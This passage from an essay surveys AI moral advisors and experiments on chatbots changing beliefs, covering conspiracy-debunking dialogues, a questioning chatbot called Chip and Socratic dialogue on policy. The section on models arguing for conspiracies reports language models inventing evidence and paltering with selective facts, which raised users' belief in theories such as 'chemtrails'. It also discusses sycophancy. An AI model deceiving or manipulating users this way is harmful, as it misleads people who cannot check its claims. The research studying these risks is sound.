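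The separate profile guards against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. An opponent that made up its position during the conversation might move toward the user's, or just state the opposite of whatever she said.

However, most positions have more than one opposite. Suppose Marta says her father should stay at home because it's his life. Her opponent could put his safety first, or the strain on her brother, or her duty to take her father into her own home. Each argument would expose a different weakness in her view, but she sees only the one the model happens to write. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues recognize a related risk, that biased models will offer "the appearance of pluralism without genuine diversity". The humility assessment is also biased, because it could mark down someone who has good reasons to be certain that torture is wrong.

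Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026. The risks raised there include users arguing only to win, becoming more entrenched in their views, or coming to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet measured CONSIDER's effects on users.

### Authority and inspiration

Landes and colleagues classify advisors by how people learn from them. An "authority machine" tells people what is right, and an "inspiration machine" gets them to see it for themselves. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. If he tells Sonja, her knowledge depends on his being reliable, but if he points at the window, it depends on what she sees herself.

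Landes and colleagues give several reasons to prefer inspiration in moral matters. Understanding why stealing from a friend is wrong lets a person deal with new cases that they might miss if they had only learned that it is wrong. People also owe it to their community to think for themselves, because otherwise they leave that work to others and nobody catches the authorities' mistakes. And because virtue takes practice, they compare taking moral advice on trust to skipping "leg day at the gym". Inspiration also has an advantage when the advisor is an AI, because it works even if the speaker doesn't understand the subject. For example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja got her statistics wrong, and one day the joke makes her think back over her draft and realize that she did.

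By this standard, machines that decide for people are the purest authority machines. Landes and colleagues also put the advisors proposed by Savulescu and Maslen and by Giubilini and Savulescu in this class, at least if the advisors don't give reasons for their recommendations. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they may be especially willing to defer to a machine that uses their own. Landes and colleagues count the Socratic assistant and iSAGE as inspiration machines, and they do not classify Volkman and Gabriels' mentors. Voinea, one of Landes's two co-authors, also worked on the iSAGE proposal.

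The favorable grades seem too generous. They rest largely on both systems' use of dialogue, but Landes and colleagues themselves say that a system's effect depends on how the user takes its output, and that even an assertion can make someone think. Marta could easily treat iSAGE as an authority on who she really is.

There is a bigger problem if the worry is that an advisor might steer people. Suppose Rahij would rather stay in. He points Sonja to the window where she can see the rain, and not to the one on the other side of the house, where the sky is clearing. She sees the rain for herself and stays home as he wanted, without deferring to anyone.

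### What researchers have tested

Two experiments are relevant to these designs, although neither tested a complete moral advisor. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 university students discussed whether a driverless car should swerve, killing its passenger but saving ten pedestrians, stay on course, or choose at random. They talked online for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human, while in others the third member was secretly an AI based on GPT-5, which was either supportive and consensus-seeking or contrarian and skeptical. About a quarter of the people in the AI groups detected it.

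Jin and colleagues checked whether each claim came with a reason or a qualification. On average, 86% of a person's claims did in groups with a supportive AI, compared with 77% in groups with a contrarian AI and 76% in all-human groups. The supportive AI's advantage over a third human was about 10 percentage points (Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.4), but this estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 points. The contrarian AI did no better than a third human. This is slight evidence against Mill's idea that opposition makes people understand their own reasons, though the discussions lasted only ten minutes and the score counts reasons without judging whether they are good. Jin and colleagues think the contrarian AI broadened the range of values discussed, but their clearest evidence is more talk about care, which already dominated in every group.

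About a fifth of the students changed their decision. The estimated probability of changing was 30 percent with the contrarian AI, 21 percent with the supportive AI and 17 percent in the human-only groups. The range for the contrarian groups runs from 15 to 51 percent, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real. The analysis counted only whether people changed their minds, not in which direction, so even a strong push toward one of the answers might not have shown up.

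Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, did measure direction. They asked 527 American Republicans and Democrats to argue about issues such as voting by mail. Some argued for their own view and others argued against it. Most argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, which always took the opposite side, while 58 people wrote an essay alone. The chatbot either debated to win or discussed the issue collaboratively, with openers like "Help me see what I'm missing".

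People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than people who played devil's advocate (*d* = 0.20). Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because playing devil's advocate in classroom debates has made students' opinions less polarized. People who defended their own view against the chatbot also moved further than those who defended theirs in an essay (*d* = 0.43), although few people wrote essays. The chatbot's style made little difference to people defending their own view, but the devil's advocates' hostility toward people who disagreed with them fell further after a collaborative discussion than after a debate (*d* = 0.26).

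Hostility also fell among people who had defended their own view, but it had risen again when they returned two weeks later. The second session was about a different issue, so this doesn't show how long the change lasted on the original one. The devil's advocates became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives during those two weeks (*d* = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues had not planned to test for this improvement, and a third of the participants never came back, so the finding needs another study.

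In CONSIDER, the user states her view and an AI argues for the opposite, much as in the conversations that changed people's views most. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't want to push users toward the middle, and they criticize studies that count a move from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration as a success. Someone who moves this way may have reconsidered, but may also have been tired or have deferred to the chatbot. Their tool could well produce such shifts anyway, and a friendly manner might not prevent them.

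### Who chooses the viewpoints

An advisor that always takes the other side pushes supporters of voting by mail toward opposing it and opponents toward supporting it. Across a population these shifts might cancel out, and nobody could accuse the operator of favoring a side. But the advisor would still steer each user away from her original view, even when that view was right.

With several mentors, the direction depends on who is on the panel. A Confucian mentor might press Marta on what a daughter owes her father, and a Stoic on accepting what she can't control. Neither is likely to bring up her brother, who does most of the driving to the hospital. A mentor who cared about fairness between siblings would change the balance, and so might the order in which the mentors speak. There is also no neutral way to allocate seats. In a society that accepted slavery, giving each view equal seats would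 have treated the slaveholder's view as no worse than the abolitionist's, and allocating seats by popularity would have left the abolitionist with hardly any.

The mentors may also be less different than they sound. If they all run on the same language model, they could share its blind spots despite using different vocabularies. Training them separately would help, as would having Confucians check the Confucian mentor.

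An advisor that offers several viewpoints can therefore still steer the user, largely through which viewpoints it offers. This is still an improvement, because Marta can look at the list of mentors, notice that none of them speaks for her brother, and ask for one who does. She never saw the questions that her Socratic assistant passed over, and she still can't see which arguments the Confucian mentor left out.

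## Conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Philosophers have mostly had to guess how the AI advisors they propose would affect people's beliefs. There is more evidence about conversations on conspiracy theories, because researchers have had thousands of people discuss these theories with a language model and measured their beliefs before and after.

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people with bad intentions. Psychologists often treat belief in these theories as a clear example of resistance to evidence. One common explanation is that the theories meet psychological needs, such as feeling in control or unique, so facts should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the facts people had been offered were too generic. One person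 may think the US government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001 because of how the steel in the towers failed, and another because of who profited from the wars that followed. A leaflet about steel would not address the second person's reason, but a language model can respond to whichever reason a person gives.

### The 2024 experiments

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. The analysis included only people whose rating was at least 50.

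The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a treatment or control conversation with the same model. In the treatment group, the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. The control group talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes. Afterward, everyone rated the same sentence again.

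In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 percent in the treatment group and 1 percent in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the falls were 19 and 3 percent, and the difference was 12.3 points. Selecting people for high ratings can cause regression to the mean, but the control group's small declines show that this explains little of the change.

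The corresponding values of Cohen's *d* were 1.15 and 0.79, which are very large for an eight-minute conversation. They are large partly because the experiments left out everyone whose first rating was below 50, which reduced the spread of the first ratings. Both values imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. The change in points is easier to interpret than *d*. After the first experiment's conversations, 27 percent of the treatment group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. So most people became less sure but still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

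The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Belief had not measurably risen again at either point. About a third of the participants had dropped out by the second follow-up, and the dropout rate was nearly the same in both groups.

The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. Participants in the first experiment had rated their belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories at the start. In the treatment group, belief in these fell by about 3 points on average, and most of that fall remained two months later. For theories that a participant initially believed, the fall was 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall looks like regression to the mean, since this analysis again includes only theories with high initial ratings. In the second experiment,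 people in the treatment group became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory.

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims from a sample of the conversations, because an AI that invented its evidence might have been just as persuasive. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief didn't fall among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. There were too few of them to conclude much more, but this is some evidence that the model didn't simply talk people out of whatever conspiracy they named, even though the researchers had instructed it to.

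The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Some participants were grateful. One, who had been wondering about the Illuminati, a supposed secret society that runs the world, said it was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

### The correction to the data

*Science*, which published the study, later attached an editorial expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had told the journal that the screening rules in the article didn't match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset.

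In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of believers in the main analyses drops from 2,190 to 2,044, but the average fall in belief is still about 20 percent and lasts two months. The journal doesn't seem to have published a formal correction by early December 2026.

New experiments are more reassuring than a corrected analysis, which can't rule out problems in how the researchers collected the data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

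### Which ingredients mattered

In the original conversations, the model gave evidence, but it was also polite, wrote at length, seemed impartial and responded to each person individually. Any of these might have persuaded people. To separate their effects, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) randomly assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers to eight versions of the conversation, using GPT-4.

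| Version | How it differed from the standard version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No difference | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The model explained the evidence, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants knew they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
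| General statement | The sentence people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | People rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Two of the versions changed how belief was measured. One addressed the possibility that, if the statement a person rates includes her own evidence, a lower rating might mean only that she has given up that evidence and not the theory. The other addressed the possibility that writing out her reasons just before rating her belief might affect the rating. Neither change made a detectable difference.

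Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one. When the model couldn't use evidence, it said that the theory was false and used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, often asking people to think of those the event had hurt. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the others. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect without facts. The later version reports a small effect of 3.8 points, but this experiment had no control group, so some of that could be regression to the mean.

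Each of the other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Appearing neutral might therefore add a point or two that the experiment missed.

The "inform only" version is the most relevant to moral advisors because the model was not told to persuade. It was told to describe the evidence, explain which claims were true, and say what this implied about the theory. People's beliefs changed just as much as when it was told to persuade them. An advisor can therefore change minds a good deal by reporting what it takes the facts to be, without being told what people should end up believing. This is desirable if its facts are right.

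Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate how much each conversation relied on various strategies. Belief fell further when the AI relied more on evidence and rebuttal or cited more sources and experts, but not when it did more to build rapport. These are only correlations, but participants whose belief had fallen also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic.

A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent.

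#### Did people just defer to the machine?

A person who can't check a claim about the melting point of steel in eight minutes has to decide whether to believe the AI. If people believed it because they think computers are objective, the facts it gave might have done little to change their minds.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. A language model wrote all the replies, but some of the 955 participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human expert. Belief in conspiracies fell by similar amounts in both groups. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, concludes that people are persuaded by the quality of the arguments and not by who delivers them.

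That goes a little too far, because the experiment shows only that people don't need to think they are talking to a machine. People also defer to human experts, so a stranger with no credentials would have been a harder test. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments in *Just the Facts*, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change. But people with low trust still changed their beliefs by almost 11 points, so deference to AI can't be the main explanation.

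Some deference is unavoidable here, but Howell worries least when people take an expert's word on a fact, such as how hot a fire burned.

### Prejudice and breaking news

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied conspiracy theories that have been central to prejudice against Jews for centuries. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, they report that conversations with AI reduced belief in these theories too.

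If these conversations change beliefs by presenting facts, they should work less well when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. They ran another in the days after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more was known. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second all suspected a conspiracy. Each participant either discussed it with a model that argued against it, read a list of the known facts, or talked with the model about something else.

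Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation reduced belief by about 7 points in both experiments (*d* of 0.38 and 0.37). It also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. The effect is smaller than for older theories, but it is still surprising in the Trump experiment because the model had so little information about the shooting. The conversation didn't increase trust in the official explanation of that attack, perhaps because there was no clear one yet.

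The later effects are mixed. Two months after the first shooting, police caught a second gunman on Trump's property. People who had talked with the model about the first attempt were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a deadly attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no difference to people's answers. The conversation reduced general conspiracy beliefs by 3.3 points, but this only just reached statistical significance.

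Such conversations can also fail. In one test, most people's views barely changed, whatever the topic, even though the rebuttals were personalized and polite. The model sometimes strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which may partly explain this. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, even belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group.

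### Why these conversations weren't Socratic

The AI in these conversations argued for a fixed conclusion from the start, whereas Lara and Deckers' assistant is supposed to leave the conclusion to the user. Costello told Neuroscience News that in every round the AI gave "page-long, highly detailed accounts" of why the theory was false. Most of the reduction in belief came from a single message, so it didn't depend on the user's answers. Some press coverage has wrongly described the conversations as Socratic questioning, but they are not direct evidence about Socratic assistants.

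The conversations did resemble the Socratic proposal in that the AI looked neutral. In *Just the Facts*, the standard instructions described the AI to participants as "neutral and non-judgmental", but the AI was instructed to change their minds, which the description didn't reveal. Admitting the aim barely reduced the effect, so the researchers could have been open about it.

The AI did ask questions in these conversations. *Just the Facts* includes Socratic questioning among 16 strategies that the AI might use. Questioning tended to occur with rapport-building more than with presenting evidence, and rapport-building didn't predict belief change. This is only weak evidence against questioning, because the analysis grouped the strategies and questioning didn't fit well into any group.

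The version without facts also doesn't settle whether an assistant that supplies no evidence would have much influence, because its instructions banned critical thinking and all reason-based persuasion too. The AI couldn't ask someone how thousands of people had kept a secret for fifty years, as a Socratic assistant could. Testing a Socratic assistant would take a different experiment, with a chatbot that mainly asks questions.

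The conversations about the Trump shooting offer a better clue. Costello and colleagues compared the AI's tactics in them with those it had used on older theories. With few facts available, the AI relied less on evidence and used more of its sentences to urge caution, recommend credible sources, and ask questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. The share of sentences used for questions was about 5 percentage points higher.

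"What evidence would change your mind?" is a good question that would fit on Lara and Deckers's list. In this experiment, a model with an assigned target used it, partly because it had run short of other ways to persuade. A persuader may therefore use Socratic questions without being told to, so their presence doesn't reveal whether the AI is steering the user toward a set conclusion. The experiment doesn't show how much the questions contributed to the effect.

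### When the model argued for the conspiracy

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it.

One participant initially thought there was a 49 percent chance that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it. The participant's replies became bolder. They first remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behavior, and later said that people needed to stand up to those in power. By the end of the conversation, their rating had risen to 99 percent. The researchers then revealed the deception and had the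 AI correct its false claims, for example by explaining that the trails behind planes are condensation. After the correction, the participant's rating was 10 percent.

Few people moved that far, but the averages were large in both directions.

| Model | Average fall when arguing against | Average rise when arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
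| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only about a fifth of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points even though the researchers had asked it to raise belief. This is reassuring, but it also means that OpenAI's training determined which way people moved, rather than the user or the operator.

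Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracies by about two thirds, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. This was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead, but it was less persuasive even when it didn't. Accuracy gives only partial protection, however. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy still raised belief by 11.5 points. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, which is known as paltering. Marta's assistant did something similar when it gave her an accurate figure about falls and none about care homes.

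People were poor judges of which AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the AI that debunked them, and its arguments as stronger. They rated the two as about equally unbiased, so asking users whether their advisor was fair is not a good way to find out. The participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for one may have seemed agreeable.

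The results weren't completely symmetrical. Arguing against a theory was more likely to produce very large changes than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. Debunking changed what they were willing to post far more than promoting did. Corrections brought average belief below where it had started, but people received them only because the researchers knew that the AI had misled them.

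### From conspiracy theories to moral questions

The researchers didn't ask participants what was right or wrong in any of these experiments. The Kirk experiment came closest, because it measured support for political violence. Support didn't fall, but it was already so low that it had little room to do so.

The results apply most directly to the factual beliefs behind a moral judgement. Marta's view about her father depends partly on how likely he is to fall again, just as a belief about the moon landing may depend on why the flag seemed to wave. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to check such facts, and the experiments suggest that this part of the design would be effective. If an AI can weaken a belief someone has held for years, it could probably influence Marta, who is already unsure. It could do this honestly, but the experiments with misleading models suggest that selectively chosen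 facts would also influence her.

These results are much less informative about the nurse's choice between loyalty to a friend and the rules on safety checks, because she could know every relevant fact and still be undecided. In the version without facts, appeals to feeling barely changed anyone's belief. This is only limited reassurance, because they might influence the nurse much more. Whether the moon landing happened doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, so people had good reason to ignore appeals to feeling. Sympathy for a patient or a friend, however, is relevant to what the nurse should do.

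It would also be hard to tell whether a conversation had helped her. If it made her 12 points less sure that she should report her colleague, a fact-checker could confirm every claim in the conversation and still not know whether her earlier or later view was right.

The lasting change after two months doesn't show that people had adopted the arguments as their own reasons, either. The follow-ups measured what people believed, and *Just the Facts* asked for their reasons only right after the conversation. Someone who remembers why the flag on the moon seemed to wave would give the same rating as someone who remembers only that an AI had explained it. This may not matter much for a belief about the moon landing, but it matters more for a moral view, because most defenders of Socratic assistants want people to be able to say why they hold it.

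## Two trials of chatbots that mainly ask questions

A chatbot that asks people for their reasons and doubts, without offering evidence, resembles Lara and Deckers' assistant much more than Costello and colleagues' model does, because that model was told to persuade people with facts. Researchers have run large trials of two such chatbots, one that asked people about conspiracy theories they believed and another that asked about gun control, abortion and voter ID, where people's views rest partly on moral values. People's views shifted in both trials, but it is not obvious how much of the shift the questions caused.

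### Chip, the street epistemologist

Street epistemology is a method of talking with people about how they came to believe something and whether that was a reliable way to find out the truth. The questioner explores the belief without arguing against it, but may still have a conclusion in mind. The philosopher Peter Boghossian described the method in his 2014 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*.

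These conversations take a long time, so testing them on large samples had been too expensive and the evidence for them was anecdotal. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built some of the main techniques into Chip, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They told participants that Chip would only ask questions, not state facts or opinions.

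Chip first reminds the person of a theory she has agreed with and offers several possible meanings, so that she can choose the one she means. It asks whether the belief matters to her and how she came to hold it. It then asks what reservations she has and how she would view evidence against the belief, and it gently challenges her assumptions. Finally, it asks whether the belief has affected any big decisions in her life, summarizes the conversation, and checks that she accepts the summary. It asks one question at a time and has instructions not to praise or evaluate her answers.

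Chip's instructions don't describe the theory as false, but they are slanted toward doubt. Chip has to "gently guide" people toward contradictions and poorly justified beliefs, and its summary has to highlight where they seemed willing to reconsider. It never has to ask what evidence would make someone more confident. An operator who wanted to strengthen a belief could keep the friendly tone and reverse these instructions.

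Meyer and colleagues published two of the conversations. In one, a participant nicknamed Francis believed that someone had murdered Jeffrey Epstein, the financier accused of sex trafficking, to protect other people. Francis said the belief wasn't personally important and had come from "chatter" over the years. When Chip asked about possible evidence for the official cause of death, Francis replied that undeniable proof would settle the matter. Chip described this in its summary as a willingness to change views, and Francis accepted the summary. But Francis had conceded very little, because almost anybody would give up a belief if shown undeniable proof against it.

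The other participant believed that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps natural cures for cancer from the public because of pressure from drug companies. When the participant said that the government was more to blame than the agency, Chip acknowledged the correction but went back to blaming the agency in its summary. The participant also mentioned a doctor who had prescribed a medicine that would have been fatal if not for a second opinion. This was probably the most revealing answer in the conversation, because it might explain the distrust, but Chip went straight on to the summary. A good human questioner would have asked more about it, and a newer model might have too, since GPT-4 is now several generations old.

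### How much belief fell

In the survey, 2,036 Americans rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. Meyer and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of them to reflect on a conspiracy theory. They dropped anyone who had rated every theory below 6 and gave everyone else the theory they had rated closest to 8. These people then talked with Chip for about five minutes, wrote down their doubts about the theory, or wrote down their reasons for believing it. The remaining quarter wrote down doubts about a claim they accepted about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone rated their theory or food claim again immediately afterward.

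Belief fell significantly after all four tasks. Meyer and colleagues' regression, which covers 1,236 people, implies a drop of roughly half a point for the food claims. The table shows how much further belief fell after each of the other tasks, adjusted for age, education, gender and race.

| Task | Extra fall compared with the food task (points out of 10) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with Chip | 0.06 | 0.16 |
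| Listing doubts about the theory | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Listing reasons for the theory | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. With standard errors this large, none of the differences between tasks is statistically significant. Listing doubts may have worked slightly better than talking with Chip, or just as well. Chip is unlikely to have worked much better than an empty text box.

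People's beliefs about food weakened about as much as their beliefs about conspiracies, so the procedure doesn't seem to weaken false beliefs in particular. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to make people doubt things that are true, at least for a while. They also write that the method respects autonomy and "avoids manipulation", but it seems doubtful that this is true for every operator, because whoever runs the chatbot chooses which beliefs it questions.

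Belief also fell when people listed only reasons in favor of a theory, which is more puzzling. If the doubts changed people's minds, a task that never mentioned doubts should have had less effect. Perhaps people tried to write down their reasons and found that they had fewer than they thought. But the fall may also have had little to do with any of the tasks.

#### What an untreated group would have shown

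The trial had no group that simply rated a statement twice. Meyer and colleagues had selected high ratings, so some ratings would probably have dropped anyway through regression to the mean. The food group doesn't solve this problem, since its members also had high ratings and also reflected on what they believed.

Regression doesn't seem to account for the whole half-point fall, which is about 6 percent of a rating near 8. In the control groups of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, belief fell by only 1 to 3 percent. But the comparison is rough, because people in those experiments had named and described their own theories, which may have made their ratings steadier than quick answers to a list of seven.

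Regression to the mean could also explain who changed and who didn't. Meyer and colleagues found no significant fall in belief among the third of participants most inclined to see events as the work of conspirators. They conclude that the people who worry policymakers most may be immune to this kind of reflection. However, someone who agrees with most conspiracy theories and rates one of them an 8 is probably reporting her usual view. An 8 from someone who rejects most of them is more likely to be higher than her usual rating, and so to drop the next time she answers, whatever she does in between. This explanation is less convincing for the food claims, which the most conspiracy-minded people were also less inclined to revise.

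People who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate also showed no significant change. This seems to count against the idea that reflection helps people who care about the truth. However, Meyer and colleagues suspect that the question about accuracy really measured how certain people already were. That seems plausible, since someone who is sure of a belief might think she is being asked whether she stands by it.

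Participants gave the second rating minutes after the first, and there was no follow-up, so anyone whose belief returned to its old level by the evening still counted as having changed.

### Socratic dialogue about guns and abortion

*Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 people in total. The experiments took place on deliberation.io, a website that researchers at Stanford and MIT built for public debate on policy.

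The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should have the right to buy guns. Its public registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley and colleagues, 2025), describes five conditions, with 300 people planned for each.

| Condition | What people did | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered a language model's open-ended questions about their argument | |
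| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their own view | Thinking about the issue alone |
| Emotional regulation | Worked with a model on their feelings about the issue | Calming down |
| Grammar correction | Used a model that improved only their wording | Using AI, and writing more clearly |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | The passage of time |

The Socratic model had instructions to probe people's reasoning without giving answers or opinions. Participants marked their position on a slider from −5 to +5. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after the reflective paragraph, the emotional exercise or the grammar correction. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because people with extreme positions in the other groups would have regressed too. The comparison with the reflective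 paragraph suggests that the model's questions had an effect that writing alone did not. In the trial of Chip, questions had no such advantage.

The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID, with a planned sample of 4,000. People with extreme views again gave more moderate answers on the slider. They also donated more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments. But this experiment had no reflection task, so it can't show whether reflecting without a chatbot would have had the same effect on views on abortion.

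Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe the effect on people's positions as "substantial" in *DELIBERATION.IO*. But their chart of it extends only 0.4 standard deviations in each direction, so the average effect was below medium by the usual conventions. According to the registry, the first experiment ran from February 6 to 28, 2025, and was registered on February 26. If those dates are right, much of the data may have come in before the plan was public, although the researchers could have fixed the plan privately before they started.

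After a month, only some of the effects had lasted. People changed very little on issues they hadn't discussed. This result gives little support to Lara's hope that SocrAI would train people to decide well without it. If the dialogue had taught people a better way of thinking, they might have applied it to other issues. But a few minutes of practice may be too little to teach that.

#### Who moved, and what they noticed

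Views changed most among people who were unsure to begin with, who seldom talked with members of the other party, and who tended to follow political leaders. This could be good news, because someone who has borrowed an opinion from a party leader may never have examined it, and a few questions might be enough to reveal that. But people who readily pick up opinions from politicians may also pick up cues from a chatbot, for example by sensing that it would be reasonable to concede something.

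People in the Socratic condition felt as much in control as those in the other conditions. Enríquez takes this as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. But people would also have felt in control if the model had influenced them without their noticing.

### More perspectives or better arguments

People became more moderate after talking with the Socratic model, even though it asked them for arguments supporting their own view, which sounds like it would make them more extreme. Enríquez analyzed the conversations and found that this happened because people considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. This fits poorly with theories of deliberation that expect people to move closer together by exchanging better reasons.

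Pei and colleagues, whose paper describes the same platform, report that Socratic dialogue did lead to more thoughtful arguments. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In the registered plan, thoughtfulness was to be scored on clarity, coherence and depth, but the chart in the platform paper adds diversity. Mentioning more points of view could have raised people's scores on that measure without improving their logic. In addition, the scores were for the comments people wrote for the debate, while Enríquez analyzed their conversations with the model.

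Thinking about other people's perspectives helps in many moral disagreements. Marta might understand her brother much better if a few questions made her imagine a month of driving their father to the hospital. But understanding him is different from finding out that her own view is mistaken, which Lara and Deckers' checks on facts and logic are supposed to help her do. It also matters whose perspective the chatbot raises, as it does with a panel of mentors. A question about "a victim's family" leaves the user less choice than one about "someone who disagrees".

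The text analysis can't prove that considering other perspectives made participants' views more moderate. Someone whose views had started to moderate for another reason, such as wanting to seem fair, would probably also mention the other side more.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Another possible explanation is that questions make people notice how little they understand. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure she knows how a zipper works until she has to describe what each part does.

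Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied this idea to politics in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*. They asked people to explain in detail how a policy would bring about its effects. People then felt they understood the policy less well, and their opinions of it became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting a policy did not produce these changes. This difference makes sense, because a person can have plenty of reasons to want lower carbon emissions without being able to explain how a carbon tax would reduce them.

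This explanation doesn't fit the chatbot trials very well. The Stanford model asked people to support their views, which is closer to listing reasons than to explaining a mechanism. Chip asked where a belief came from and what might count against it. It did ask Francis for details of the supposed cover-up, such as who was responsible, but only as an example of an assumption that might lack evidence.

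The political effect has also failed to replicate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Explaining a policy still made people feel they understood it less well, but their positions stayed just as extreme. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people were, if anything, more extreme when they put their understanding of a policy into words.

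Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. This makes it more surprising that belief fell when Meyer and colleagues asked people for reasons to believe a conspiracy theory. It also strengthens the suspicion that part of the fall in every group came from regression to the mean, or just from answering the same question twice.

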